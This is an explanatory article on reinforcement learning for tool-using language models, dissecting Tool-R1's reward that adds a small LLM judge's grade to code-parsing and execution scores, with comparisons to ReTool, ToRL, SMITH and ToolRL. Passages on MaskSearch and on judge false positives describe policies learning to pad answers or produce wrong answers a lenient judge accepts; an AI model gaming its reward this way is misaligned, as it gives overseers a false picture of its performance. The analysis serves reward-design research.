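# Training tool-using language models with rewards that combine an LLM judge's grading and code-execution success

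## How does reinforcement learning train a language model to use tools?

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Training an LLM this way requires tasks, a setting in which to attempt them, and a reward, but no worked solutions for it to copy.

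Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to work with tools such as search engines, file readers and a Python interpreter. The reward for some systems, including Tool-R1 (2025), combines a second language model's judgment of the final answer with a measure of whether the trained model's code ran without error. Only the second model's judgment assesses whether the answer is right, and that model makes mistakes.

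### One attempt at a task

Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and one full attempt at a task a *trajectory*. In *Tool-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes a thought in plain language and then a block of Python code. A program outside the model runs the code and appends the output, called the *observation*, to the text so far. The policy reads the longer text and writes its next thought. Variables persist between blocks, so later code can use earlier results. The tools are separate Python functions for searching the web, opening a given page, reading spreadsheets and PDFs, and answering questions about images. Another function submits the final answer and ends the trajectory, which can last up to ten rounds in training.

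In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the model had to find the date on which somebody attached a certain label to an old issue in the GitHub repository of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Before training, the model searched once, found an issue that closed on 1 January 2021, and submitted that date, noting that it was a guess. After training, it searched and got no usable date, opened the repository's issue page and got nothing there either, then reworded its search and read that the issue closed on 15 April 2018. It submitted that date, and Zhang and colleagues present the answer as accurate. But the search result gave the date the issue closed, not the date the label was attached, so the evidence doesn't quite support the answer. A check of the answer alone would still give the attempt full marks.

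*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) expresses the loop in mathematical notation. A trajectory y is a sequence of actions and observations, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on, ending with an action that returns the answer. R(y) is the reward for the whole sequence, and the policy is trained to raise the average of R(y) over all tasks and all the attempts it might make at them.

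### Scoring the result or scoring the steps

R(y) in that description is an *outcome reward*, a single score for a whole trajectory based on its result. In the simplest version, it is 1 if a checker finds the answer correct and 0 if not. A *process reward* instead scores each intermediate step and adds up the scores.

*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an outcome reward needs only a stored correct answer (the *reference answer*), whereas step scores require human annotation or a separately trained scoring model. Tool use makes step scores even harder to obtain. Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Engine* that an agent can reach the same objective through different sequences of tool calls. Scoring against one correct sequence would penalize good attempts that used another. Developers can therefore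 often score only the final answer with some confidence.

A single reward at the end of an attempt gives the model little information to learn from. The search agent in *Rufus-Air* (2026) can make up to 100 tool calls in one attempt, and they all share one final reward. Working out which steps earned the reward is the *credit assignment* problem, which gets harder as attempts get longer, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026).

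There is evidence for scoring individual steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) had scoring models each pick the best of up to 500 candidate solutions to mathematics problems. The model trained on step-by-step labels picked better than those trained on outcomes, at every amount of training data. Checking final answers credits solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, though the paper acknowledges that its mathematics dataset may exaggerate this problem. The comparison also tested only choosing among finished solutions, which is easier than guiding the training of a policy that adapts to its reward.

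For tool use, however, *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) reports that sensible-looking rewards for each turn of a conversation can do catastrophically worse than one score at the end. It attributes this to a mismatch between what those rewards distinguished and how the algorithm compared attempts, not to wrong reward values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that badly specified step rewards are easier to exploit. Some developers compromise. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a tool call in the wrong format ends the attempt at once with a reward of −1, and attempts that finish normally get a score for their outcome.

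### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most of these systems learn from scores using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO has the policy attempt the same task many times and compares the attempts' scores with each other. A score of 1 means little by itself, because the policy may nearly always solve that task.

For each task the policy produces a group of G attempts, and a scorer gives each one a reward, r₁ to r_G. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the attempt's *advantage*:

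A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If two of the eight attempts in a group are right and score 1, and the other six are wrong and score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt then gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If six were right and two wrong, the right attempts would get +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. In general, if a share p of the group scores 1, those attempts get √((1 − p)/p) and the rest get −√(p/(1 − p)), so training reinforces each right attempt more strongly when fewer attempts in the group are right.

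For each token in an attempt, the algorithm then divides the probability that the current policy gives the token by the probability it had when the attempt was written, and multiplies this ratio by the attempt's advantage. Training adjusts the model to increase this product, which makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. To keep the changes small, the algorithm removes any gain from moving the ratio outside a narrow band around 1 and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

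Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the NumPy attempt had come up in training and scored 1, the useless visit to the issue page would have received as strong a push as the search that found the date. The hope is that over thousands of attempts, pointless steps appear in failures as often as in successes, so the pushes cancel.

GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO uses the group average instead, but this requires more sampling because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Shao and colleagues drew 64 attempts per question. Their 7-billion-parameter model, which solved problems in plain text without tools, improved from 46.8% to 51.7%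 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a search engine with both PPO and GRPO, rewarding only the outcome. They report average relative gains of 41% for a larger model and 20% for a smaller one over baselines that rely on retrieved documents. So a model can learn tool use from a single score at the end of each attempt, at least for factual questions and one tool.

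GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score, because every advantage is then zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026), who review 58 studies of faulty reward checks in *Checking the Checkers*, note that such groups are common even when the scorer makes no mistakes. They also mention Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and so doesn't give rare successes extra weight.

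### Leaving tool output out of the update

A trajectory contains both the thoughts and code the policy wrote and the text its tools returned. A standard GRPO update would treat all of it as the policy's own output, making the contents of a web page more or less likely depending on whether the attempt succeeded. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the mistake as training the model to predict the search engine's output as if the model had chosen it. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), where the policy queries databases, the concern is that it would learn to recite database rows.

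The remedy is a *mask*, a list with a 1 for each token the policy wrote and a 0 for each token a tool returned. The update skips the tokens marked 0, but the policy still has to read them because its next step depends on them. Jin and colleagues also apply the mask to the penalty for drifting from the reference copy.

Developers commonly do this, but how much it matters in practice is less clear. *ZeroSearch* (2025) trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with and without the mask and tested both versions on seven question-answering datasets. The average score was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without. The paper describes the decline as significant, and its reward curves did drop substantially, but 1.5 points is a modest difference on one small model, and the scores were identical on two of the seven datasets. The stronger argument for masking is that the policy had no control over the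 masked tokens, so rewarding them cannot improve its choices.

### Three ways to check an answer

So far the scorer has been a black box that returns 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi classify existing scorers by how they process a response.

A *rule-based checker* compares the answer with the reference answer using fixed rules. Jin and colleagues use the strictest kind, which gives a reward only when the two strings match exactly. Other checkers allow a numerical tolerance or use algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal.

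An execution-based check runs the response, for example to see whether a program passes a set of tests. The *execution success rate* is the share of the policy's code blocks that run without error. Unlike tests, it doesn't depend on what the code produces, so a block that searches for the wrong thing and prints the result counts as a success.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that decides whether the answer is correct, usually with the reference answer in front of it.

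Rules and tests work well for grading a sum or a sorting program, but poorly for open-ended tool tasks. Zhang and colleagues used an LLM judge because reference answers to real-world questions often follow no fixed format, so a string comparison would fail many good answers. Often there is no reference answer to compare with. *CM2* (2026) observes that realistic goals for tool-using agents frequently lack a reward that a program could verify, and Feng and colleagues say the same of office work such as reconciling spreadsheets or drafting reports.

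Loosening the reward rules causes its own problems, as *MaskSearch* (2025) found when training a search agent. The first reward measured how much of the reference answer's wording appeared in the response, and the policy learned to pad its answers with irrelevant material. After a length penalty was added, the policy listed several candidate answers within the limit. Switching to a reward from a model that graded the answers raised scores by 34.71 and 19.48 over the two earlier rewards. Those scores also came from model-based grading, so part of the gain may come from training the policy with the same kind of grader that tested it. Even so, the padding shows why developers use a language model as the judge.

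### Two kinds of error

All of these scorers make mistakes. A *false negative* is a correct answer that the scorer rejects. For example, a string comparison rejects "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the scorer accepts. Feng and colleagues describe a weekly report that states a completion rate of 92% when the source rows work out to 78%. The file exists and may look professional, so a model judge that assesses the report as a whole can accept it. Programs also produce false positives. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. On their reading of the evidence, answer-matching rules mostly produce false negatives, while LLM judges mostly produce false positives.

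What counts as an error depends on what the developer wanted. If the reward should reflect sound work as well as a right answer, the NumPy attempt is arguably also a false positive, because its date is for the wrong event.

In GRPO, a judge's error on one attempt also changes the advantages of the other attempts in its group. In the earlier example, two of the eight attempts were right, and each of those got an advantage of +1.73. If the judge also accepts one of the wrong attempts, three attempts score 1 and each gets +1.29, so training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the two right ones. If the judge instead rejects one of the two right attempts, that attempt's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, and training makes a correct solution less likely.

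A judge's false positive has the most effect on hard tasks, where the policy has few correct attempts to learn from. Suppose all eight attempts at a task are wrong. An accurate judge would give them all 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. If the judge mistakenly accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest that right-or-wrong scores can produce in a group of eight.

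GRPO updates the policy using only scores, so it reinforces whatever the scorer accepts, whether or not it is correct. If the policy produces a kind of wrong answer that the judge regularly accepts, training will make such answers more common, and the reward will rise as if the policy were improving.

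## How does a reward that adds a judge's verdict to code-execution success work?

Tool-R1, published by Zhang and colleagues in September 2025, rewards each finished attempt with the sum of three scores: the judge's grade for the answer, how much of the policy's code was valid Python, and how much of the valid code ran. The paper includes the judge's instructions, the formulas and the weights, so a reader can calculate the reward for almost any attempt. It includes no test of how accurately the judge grades.

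### Grading the answer

The judge is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a freely available model from Alibaba with 3 billion parameters. It graded two larger policies, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each attempt, the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer. It doesn't receive the policy's thoughts, code or search results, so it can't tell a lucky guess from a well-researched answer.

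The judge's instructions name four criteria. The answer should be accurate when compared with the reference, complete (it covers everything in the reference), relevant (it contains nothing unnecessary) and precise (it has a suitable level of detail). The judge returns one of three labels, and the training software turns the label into a number:

R_answer = 1 for "Correct", 0.5 for "Partially Correct", 0 for "Wrong"

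The instructions give no rule for combining the four criteria into one label. An answer that gives the right date and then adds two sentences of background is accurate but not strictly relevant, and a grader could defend either "Correct" or "Partially Correct". That choice changes the reward by 0.5, nearly the maximum an attempt can earn for its code. The instructions also don't define partial correctness for a question with a single right value. If the reference answer is 17 and the policy submits 18, the answer is wrong under the accuracy criterion, but a lenient grader could label it "Partially Correct".

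Using such a small judge is practical because training produces more than 20,000 answers to grade. It makes two passes through about 1,300 questions, and the policy writes eight new attempts at a question each time. Zhang and colleagues describe the judge as lightweight, but they don't compare it with a larger model or check a sample of its labels against human grading. Neither check is in the appendix, which contains the policy's instructions, a list of the tools and some example attempts.

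### Scoring the code

The other two numbers come from counting the policy's code blocks:

R_parse = N_parsed / N_total

R_exec = N_executed / N_parsed

N_total is the number of blocks the policy wrote in the whole attempt. N_parsed is the number that are grammatical Python, and N_executed is the number that ran without an error. A missing bracket stops a block from parsing. A block can also parse and then crash, for example because it uses a variable that doesn't exist or passes a tool the wrong arguments. The policy's instructions already warn against several of these mistakes. They tell it to use only variables it has defined, to import only from a fixed list of modules, and not to pass a tool its arguments as a dictionary. The code scores therefore give the policy a reason to follow rules that it has already read. (The instructions also promise it $1,000,000 for solving the task, a sum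 with no counterpart in the reward.)

The full reward is

R = R_answer + 0.3 × R_parse + 0.3 × R_exec

The highest possible reward is 1.6, of which the answer supplies 1.

R_exec is the share of parsed blocks that run, not the share of all blocks, so an attempt with more valid Python can earn less. Suppose the policy writes five blocks and two of them run. If the other three all contain syntax errors, the parse score is 2/5 and the run score is 2/2, so the code earns 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.42. If only one contains a syntax error and the other two parse but crash, the parse score is 4/5 and the run score is 2/4, so the code earns 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.39. Using one score for the share of all blocks that ran would remove this small difference.

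Running without error is also a low standard. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the question is how many thousand hours Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon at his record marathon pace. The policy searched Wikipedia for his pace and then for the Moon's distance, and both times the tool returned a message that no such page existed. The policy supplied the pace from memory, found the distance with a simpler search, and calculated the right answer, 17. The formula counts the two failed searches as successes because they didn't crash. The attempt would earn 1.6 if the judge accepted its answer.

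### Four attempts and their rewards

| Attempt | Answer | Parsing | Running | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all code parses and runs | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Correct answer, 4 of 5 blocks parse, 2 of those 4 run | 1 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| Wrong answer, all code parses and runs | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Partly correct answer, no block parses | 0.5 | 0 | 0/0 | 0.50 |

The correct attempt loses only 0.21 even though three of its five code blocks failed. The wrong answer with clean code scores 0.60, higher than the 0.50 for the partly correct answer whose code never parses. If both came up in the same group, training would favour the wrong answer.

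The 0.50 in the table assumes that R_exec is 0 when no block parses. The formula gives zero divided by zero in that case, and Zhang and colleagues don't state how their software handles it. If a programmer instead set R_exec to 1, since no parsed block crashed, the partly correct attempt would earn 0.80 and come out ahead.

Such an attempt should be rare, however, because the policy submits its answer by calling a function named final_answer inside a code block. If none of its code parses, it has no submitted answer unless the software recovers one from its plain text, and the paper doesn't describe such a step.

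Among attempts that submit an answer, clean code never lifts one above another with a better label from the judge. Submitting an answer takes at least one block that parses and runs. With one block per round and at most ten rounds, the worst possible code has three of ten blocks that parse and one of those three that runs, which still adds 0.19 to the score. Partly correct answers therefore score between 0.69 and 1.10 and correct ones between 1.19 and 1.60, while a wrong answer can't score above 0.60. If each code term had a weight above about 0.37 instead of 0.3, a wrong answer with perfect code could outscore a partly correct answer with the worst code. Zhang and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.3.

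This preserves the judge's ranking of attempts, which can be wrong. An attempt with a wrong answer that the judge accepts earns at least 1.19, while one with a correct answer that the judge rejects earns at most 0.60, even if all its code runs without errors.

The formula also rewards attempts that do almost no work. A policy that only submits a one-line guess has written one block, which parses and runs, so it receives the full 0.6 for code. A policy that makes ten careful searches and crashes twice receives 0.54. The effect on training depends on the other attempts in the group, as a later section explains.

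### Choosing the questions

Zhang and colleagues started from three existing datasets. One came from MAT-Agent, an earlier project on tool use with images and files. The other two, HotpotQA and a similar collection, contain questions that require facts from more than one document. To remove the many questions that were too easy or too hard for the policy to learn from, they had an initial policy attempt each question ten times and kept those on which it succeeded two to eight times. About 1,300 question-answer pairs remained.

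With a right-or-wrong grade, a question that the policy always fails or always solves gives GRPO no training signal, so filtering out such questions in advance avoids wasted web searches.

The filter relies on a grader to decide which of the ten attempts succeeded, and the paper doesn't specify what that grader was. If it was the same judge, the filter can concentrate the judge's mistakes in the training data, although nobody has measured whether it did so here. For example, if the policy never answers a question correctly but the judge wrongly accepts three of its ten answers, the measured pass rate is 0.3. The filter then keeps the question as moderately difficult, and training can reinforce only wrong answers. With an accurate checker, the filter would have discarded the question. The filter can also keep a question that is too easy if the judge rejects several correct answers.

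Neither policy was trained on worked examples before reinforcement learning. Training ran for two passes through the questions on eight A100 GPUs, with four updating the model and four producing attempts.

### Reusing attempts

Producing attempts is the slow part, because each one may involve several calls to a search engine or an image model, and outside services limit how often a program can call them. Zhang and colleagues reduced the work by storing recent attempts.

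Each question has a queue of 16 attempts, the number that GRPO compares in one group. At each update, the policy writes 8 new attempts that replace the 8 oldest, so the other 8 date from the previous time the question came up. Reusing attempts this way cut training time for the 7-billion-parameter model from 41.5 hours to 22.3.

The software checks pass rates again at this stage. If a queue's pass rate falls outside 0.2 to 0.8, the software replaces the sample with one chosen at random from those inside the range. With 16 attempts, the range allows 4 to 12 successes. This rule partly protects against the worst judging error in GRPO, where every answer in a group is wrong and the judge accepts exactly one. One success in 16 is a pass rate of 0.06, so the software would discard the group before that attempt could receive its very large advantage. The rule offers no protection if the judge accepts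 4 to 12 of the wrong answers.

Stored attempts also have a drawback. An older version of the policy wrote them, so they may not show what the current policy would do. Since an attempt stays in the queue for only two rounds, the two versions shouldn't differ much. In the ablation figures below, adding the queue barely changed accuracy.

### One small model in two roles

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct both grades the answers and powers the tool the policy uses to search the web. The policy sends the tool a search query and a question, and the model reads the search results and writes a reply. This reply is often all the policy learns about a page.

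The tool's replies aren't always sensible. In one published example, the policy had to count the pages that mention nuclear energy in the 85-page version of a 2023 climate report. The tool replied that the report came in an 85-page version and a full 50-page version, and that the 50-page one was longer. The policy opened the 85-page file anyway. A file-reading tool found no mention of nuclear energy, and the policy answered 0, which matches the reference. The answer would have been the same if the file reader had loaded only the first few pages, and neither the judge nor the execution score could have detected the difference.

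Using one model for both jobs affects training in two ways. The more obvious effect is that the policy is penalized for the tool's mistakes. If the policy searches well but the small model misreads the results, the answer comes out wrong, the judge rejects it, and training makes the good search less likely. Over many attempts, this should teach the policy to ask questions that a 3-billion-parameter model can handle, which is useful with this tool but perhaps not with a better one.

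The judge may also be too lenient toward text written by its own model. The web tool uses the same model, and the policy's final answers often repeat the tool's wording. The judge sees the reference answer, which should limit any such bias. Zhang and colleagues don't test for it, though using a different model for the judge or the web tool would have been a simple check.

### Accuracy on GAIA

Zhang and colleagues tested the policies on GAIA, a set of questions that require general-purpose assistants to do web research, read files and calculate, often over many steps. They used the public validation set of 165 questions. GAIA sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty, and *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports that this set has 53 at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3.

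Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 10.30% (17 of 165 questions) to 19.39% (32), and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 15.15% (25) to 26.67% (44). The level-by-level figures for the untrained larger model add up to 24, not 25, so one of the published numbers must be slightly off. These results are from 2025, and scores have since risen considerably. On the same 165 questions, *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports 63.64% for an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model and 81.21% with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The official GAIA leaderboard lists a system combining several models at 93.36% on a separate, hidden test set.

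The untrained and trained models used the same tools and instructions, so comparing them fairly measures the effect of training. The accuracy figure is also separate from the training reward, as far as the paper describes it. An answer counts only if it matches the reference, with no partial credit. The GAIA organizers' own scoring program requires a near-exact match after normalizing the format. A policy that had only learned to satisfy a lenient judge wouldn't be expected to nearly double its score on such a test. This suggests that training against a 3-billion-parameter judge can produce real gains in multi-step tool use.

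It is harder to determine how much of the gain comes from finding more right answers. Each GAIA question has one right answer, and the organizers ask for a number or as few words as possible. The untrained model in the NumPy example submitted a date with a bracketed note saying it was a guess. Even with the right date, that submission would probably fail a near-exact match, and it would violate the judge's relevance criterion. So training could raise the GAIA score partly by teaching the policy to submit only the answer. Zhang and colleagues list delivering results in the required format among the improvements they saw, but they don't count how many of the additional correct answers came from it.

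Another problem is that GAIA's validation answers are public. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), which evaluates a different agent on the same questions, warns that an agent with web search could find them, and describes an audit of all 803 of its stored attempts for this reason. Zhang and colleagues report no such audit. Leaked answers wouldn't explain the whole difference, because the untrained models could search the web too, but a policy that has learned to search more persistently is also more likely to find them.

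The paper also compares Tool-R1 with MAT-Agent, which was trained on 20,000 questions with full worked attempts written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. MAT-Agent's two versions scored 15.15% and 16.97%. Tool-R1 scored higher after training on about 7% as many questions, with no worked attempts. But the systems started from different models, so the improvement over each starting point is more informative. The better MAT-Agent version went from 16 correct answers to 28, and the Tool-R1 version of similar size went from 17 to 32, a gain three answers larger.

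### What the execution terms added

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model repeatedly, adding one component each time. They report percentages for each level. Since the number of questions at each level is known, the percentages convert exactly into correct answers:

| Version of the 7B model | Level 1 (of 53) | Level 2 (of 86) | Level 3 (of 26) | Total (of 165) | Training hours |
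|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 | none |
| GRPO on unfiltered questions | 8 | 7 | 0 | 15 | 41.5 |
| With the difficulty filter | 14 | 13 | 0 | 27 | 41.5 |
| With the two code terms | 16 | 14 | 1 | 31 | 41.5 |
| With the queue | 15 | 14 | 1 | 30 | 22.3 |
| With the queue and replacement | 16 | 15 | 1 | 32 | 22.3 |

Adding the code terms to the reward raised accuracy from 16.36% (27 correct answers) to 18.79% (31). Two of the four extra answers were at Level 1, one at Level 2 and one at Level 3. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model had not solved any Level 3 problems before.

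A difference of four questions is too small to rely on. In the most favourable case, the model trained with the code terms correctly answered all 27 of the questions that the other model got right, plus four more. If the two models were equally good and differed on only four questions, all four would favour the same model one time in eight by chance. Any other pattern, such as ten questions gained and six lost, would be weaker evidence. The models also chose their words with some random variation (a sampling temperature of 0.6), so a second run would probably have given a slightly different count. The paper gives a single figure for each version, with no repeated runs.

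The other small differences in the table are no more certain. After GRPO on unfiltered questions, the model got two fewer answers right than with no training, and the final version, which uses the queue, got one more right than the version without it. The queue's small gain hardly matters, because the queue was meant to save time and it nearly halved the training hours. Only the difficulty filter had a large effect, adding 12 correct answers, three times the gain from the code terms. So most of the improvement came from choosing which questions to train on while the reward stayed the same.

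Even if the gain of four questions is real, the experiment can't show that code execution caused it. Zhang and colleagues introduced R_parse and R_exec together, both at a weight of 0.3, and didn't train a version with only one of them or with any other weights. Qwen2.5 was trained on a lot of Python, so its code may well parse nearly every time. R_parse would then be almost the same for all attempts and have almost no effect on training, because GRPO uses only differences within a group. But the policy also has to wrap its code in a particular format, and it may often have got the format wrong early in training, which would make R_parse the more useful signal.

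The paper doesn't report the share of code that parsed and ran at the beginning and end of training, figures that could have settled much of this. They were available for every version, because the software had to count parsed and executed blocks to calculate the reward. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the code terms made the policy's code more reliable, which was their stated purpose, or whether a policy trained on the judge's verdict alone would have learned to write code that runs anyway. The verdict alone indirectly rewards working code, since a policy whose code keeps crashing rarely reaches an answer.

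The experiments also do not test the judge as a separate component. No version replaces it with a rule-based checker or a larger model, and none gives "Partially Correct" answers a reward of 0. Zhang and colleagues ran the series of comparisons only on the smaller model, so they did not separately estimate how the code terms affected the 14-billion-parameter policy, their most accurate model.

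## What other ways are there to combine answer grading with execution checks?

Tool-R1 adds the judge's grade to the code-execution scores. Other developers leave code out of the reward, subtract a penalty when it fails, reward an answer only if a tool worked, or give the training algorithm several separate rewards. They tested these designs on different models and tasks, mostly mathematics, puzzles and function calling, and rarely on the long web research that GAIA tests.

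### Rewarding only the answer

Most reinforcement learning for tool use rewards nothing but the final answer, according to Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*. Search-R1's exact-match reward is one example. At ByteDance, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, used another to train a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a Python interpreter:

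R = 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer, −1 otherwise

In the method of Feng, Huang and colleagues, the policy puts its answer in a box, and a rule-based checker compares it with the reference. They left out any reward for runnable code to reduce reward gaming and to let the policy find its own ways of using the interpreter. They did not test whether leaving it out helps, because their ablations remove the interpreter or the reinforcement learning but none adds a code reward.

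The model scored 67.0% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. A version trained to reason only in text scored 40.0%, and one trained only to imitate worked examples with code scored 40.9%.

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, used the same reward with GRPO on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, without any worked examples first. (Under GRPO, scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 gives the same advantages.)

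The Tool-R1 experiments left open whether a policy rewarded only for its answers would still learn to write working code. In ToRL and ReTool, which trained on mathematics with a rule-based checker, it did. In ToRL, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps, and the share of code that ran without error also kept rising, though the reward counted neither. In ReTool, nearly 98% of responses contained code by the end of training, and the code in correct responses almost always ran. Tool-R1's policy has a harder job, because it has to learn the argument rules of a dozen or so separate tools, and a small language model grades it.

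### Subtracting for failed code

Li and colleagues noticed that correct responses contained working code more often than incorrect ones, and tried adding a penalty:

R = (1 or −1 for the answer) − 0.5 if the response contains code that doesn't run

The penalty didn't improve accuracy in a test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The paper's hypothesis is that the penalty pushes the model towards overly simple code, which crashes less often but also solves fewer problems.

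Crashes and wrong answers may go together simply because hard problems produce both, even if crashes do little harm. Penalizing a crash doesn't make the problem any easier. A policy that can read the error message and try again may lose nothing by crashing once, and ToRL shows the policy the last line of each error so that it can correct its code.

ToRL's penalty was also small. It was 0.5, a quarter of the 2-point difference an answer makes to the reward, whereas Tool-R1's code terms can add up to 0.6 when an answer is worth 1. ToRL also lets the policy run code only once per response by default. If the penalty experiment kept that default, the policy could not run corrected code after an error.

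A policy can also avoid this penalty by writing no code, since ToRL accepts answers in plain text. Tool-R1 prevents this by requiring the policy to submit its answer through a code block.

### Paying only when the tool works

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement. Its system, SMITH, trains one 4-billion-parameter model, the policy, both to write tools and to use them. To write a tool, the policy is given four solved examples of a type of puzzle and produces a Python function and a *schema*, a short machine-readable description of the function's name and parameters. A second model, the evaluator, receives the tool and 16 new questions. The evaluator starts as a copy of the untrained policy and is periodically updated to match the trained one.

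A question counts only if the evaluator calls the tool successfully and an LLM judge confirms that the answer matches the reference:

r_eval = (number of the 16 questions that meet both conditions) / 16

This is a *gate*, which gives credit only if the answer is right and a tool call worked. Tam and colleagues added the tool-call condition because the evaluator can solve some puzzles by reasoning in text, so a useless tool would otherwise get credit for questions that the evaluator answered by itself. The problem may remain to a lesser extent if the software checks only that a call succeeded, because an evaluator could call a useless tool, ignore its output and work out the answer.

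The gate isn't the whole reward for writing a tool. SMITH adds 0.5 if the function and the schema agree on names and parameters:

r_build = r_format + r_eval

A tool with a consistent schema earns 0.5 even if it solves none of the 16 questions. If it solves 12, it earns 0.5 + 12/16 = 1.25.

When the policy uses a tool, SMITH scores the final answer and reduces the score for each extra turn. With five turns permitted, a correct answer scores 1.76 on the first turn, about 0.90 on the third, and 0.60 on the fifth. A failed call uses up a turn, so it lowers the score even though SMITH doesn't count errors. An unnecessary call that runs without error lowers the score just as much, which an error count would miss.

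### Keeping the judge's opinion separate

SMITH also has an LLM judge read each new tool and rate its quality from 0 to 1. The judge is instructed to look for visible faults and not to simulate running the code, because simulation is unreliable. In one worked example, a neatly written function for quadratic equations is submitted for a task that includes a fifth-degree polynomial, and the correct overall rating is 1 out of 5.

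Two rules then adjust the judge's score:

r_judge = −0.5 if the code has a syntax error; half the judge's score if the function and schema disagree; the judge's score otherwise

SMITH passes r_judge and r_build to the training algorithm, DAPO (a variant of GRPO), as separate rewards instead of adding them together. Tam and colleagues call these rewards *axes*, and the judge's has its own coefficient. The separation is meant to keep a high judge score from making up for a tool that doesn't work.

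Tam and colleagues arrived at this design after a failure. An earlier version used a weighted sum:

R = r_format + r_eval + 0.5 × r_judge

Training went well for five steps and then deteriorated. The share of tools whose code and schema didn't match rose from 2.6% at step 5 to 23.9% at step 6 and 28.6% at step 7. In a typical case, the schema named a function, find_lcm, that the caller couldn't find in the code. The tools that reached the evaluator did about as well as before, solving an average of 5.26 of 8 test questions compared with 5.44, so the software's update to the evaluator after step 5 probably didn't cause the decline.

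Tam and colleagues attribute the damage to a disagreement between the two checks. When the schema named a missing function, the structural check gave the tool 0, but the judge's rule only halved its score. Their appendix gives two contradictory explanations of the damage. According to one passage, the software ends a failed attempt before the judge sees it, so the judge can't have rewarded it. According to another, the failed attempt receives a reward of about 0.2 from the judge, and GRPO reinforces it.

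The second account also fits the numbers poorly. The average logged reward for building tools was then about 2, so a broken tool with 0.2 would have beaten its group's average only if almost everything else in the group had failed too. A third account in the same appendix seems more likely, namely that the judge and the test questions both favoured code split into several helper functions, so the policy learned to write that way and the function named in the schema got lost among the helpers. But this was one run of seven steps, and the mismatch rate started at 34.9%, so the policy may simply not have settled.

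The final system did benefit from the judge:

| Version of SMITH (4B model) | Trained puzzle types | New puzzle types | Hard table questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the quality judge | 82.57 | 67.81 | 18.30 | 42.63 |
| With the quality judge | 86.61 | 78.33 | 40.40 | 42.62 |

The gain on new puzzle types is 10.5 points, well beyond the variation of about 2 points that the paper reports across repeated evaluations of the finished model. The table doesn't support Tam and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the judge's reward separate is essential, because each row uses either separate rewards or no judge. Testing that conclusion would require training the same system with r_judge added into the sum. The only run with r_judge in the sum is the one that collapsed, and it also used a different format reward and different judge instructions.

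The choice of judge may also matter. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model, Tam and colleagues replaced the larger outside judge with the policy itself. Accuracy on new puzzle types rose from 81.7% to 85.9%, but it fell from 79.4% to 74.7% on trained types and from 28.7% to 16.3% on image questions.

### Scoring each part of a tool call

All the rewards so far wait for an answer or a test result. If the developer has a stored example of the right tool call for each step, a program can grade the call itself, with no judge and without running anything. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, add up three scores for how well the policy's calls match the stored ones. The first is the overlap in tool names, from 0 to 1. The other two are the overlap in parameter names for each call and the number of parameter values that match exactly. They then rescale the total and add a point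 for correct formatting:

R = R_format + 6 × (points earned / points available) − 3

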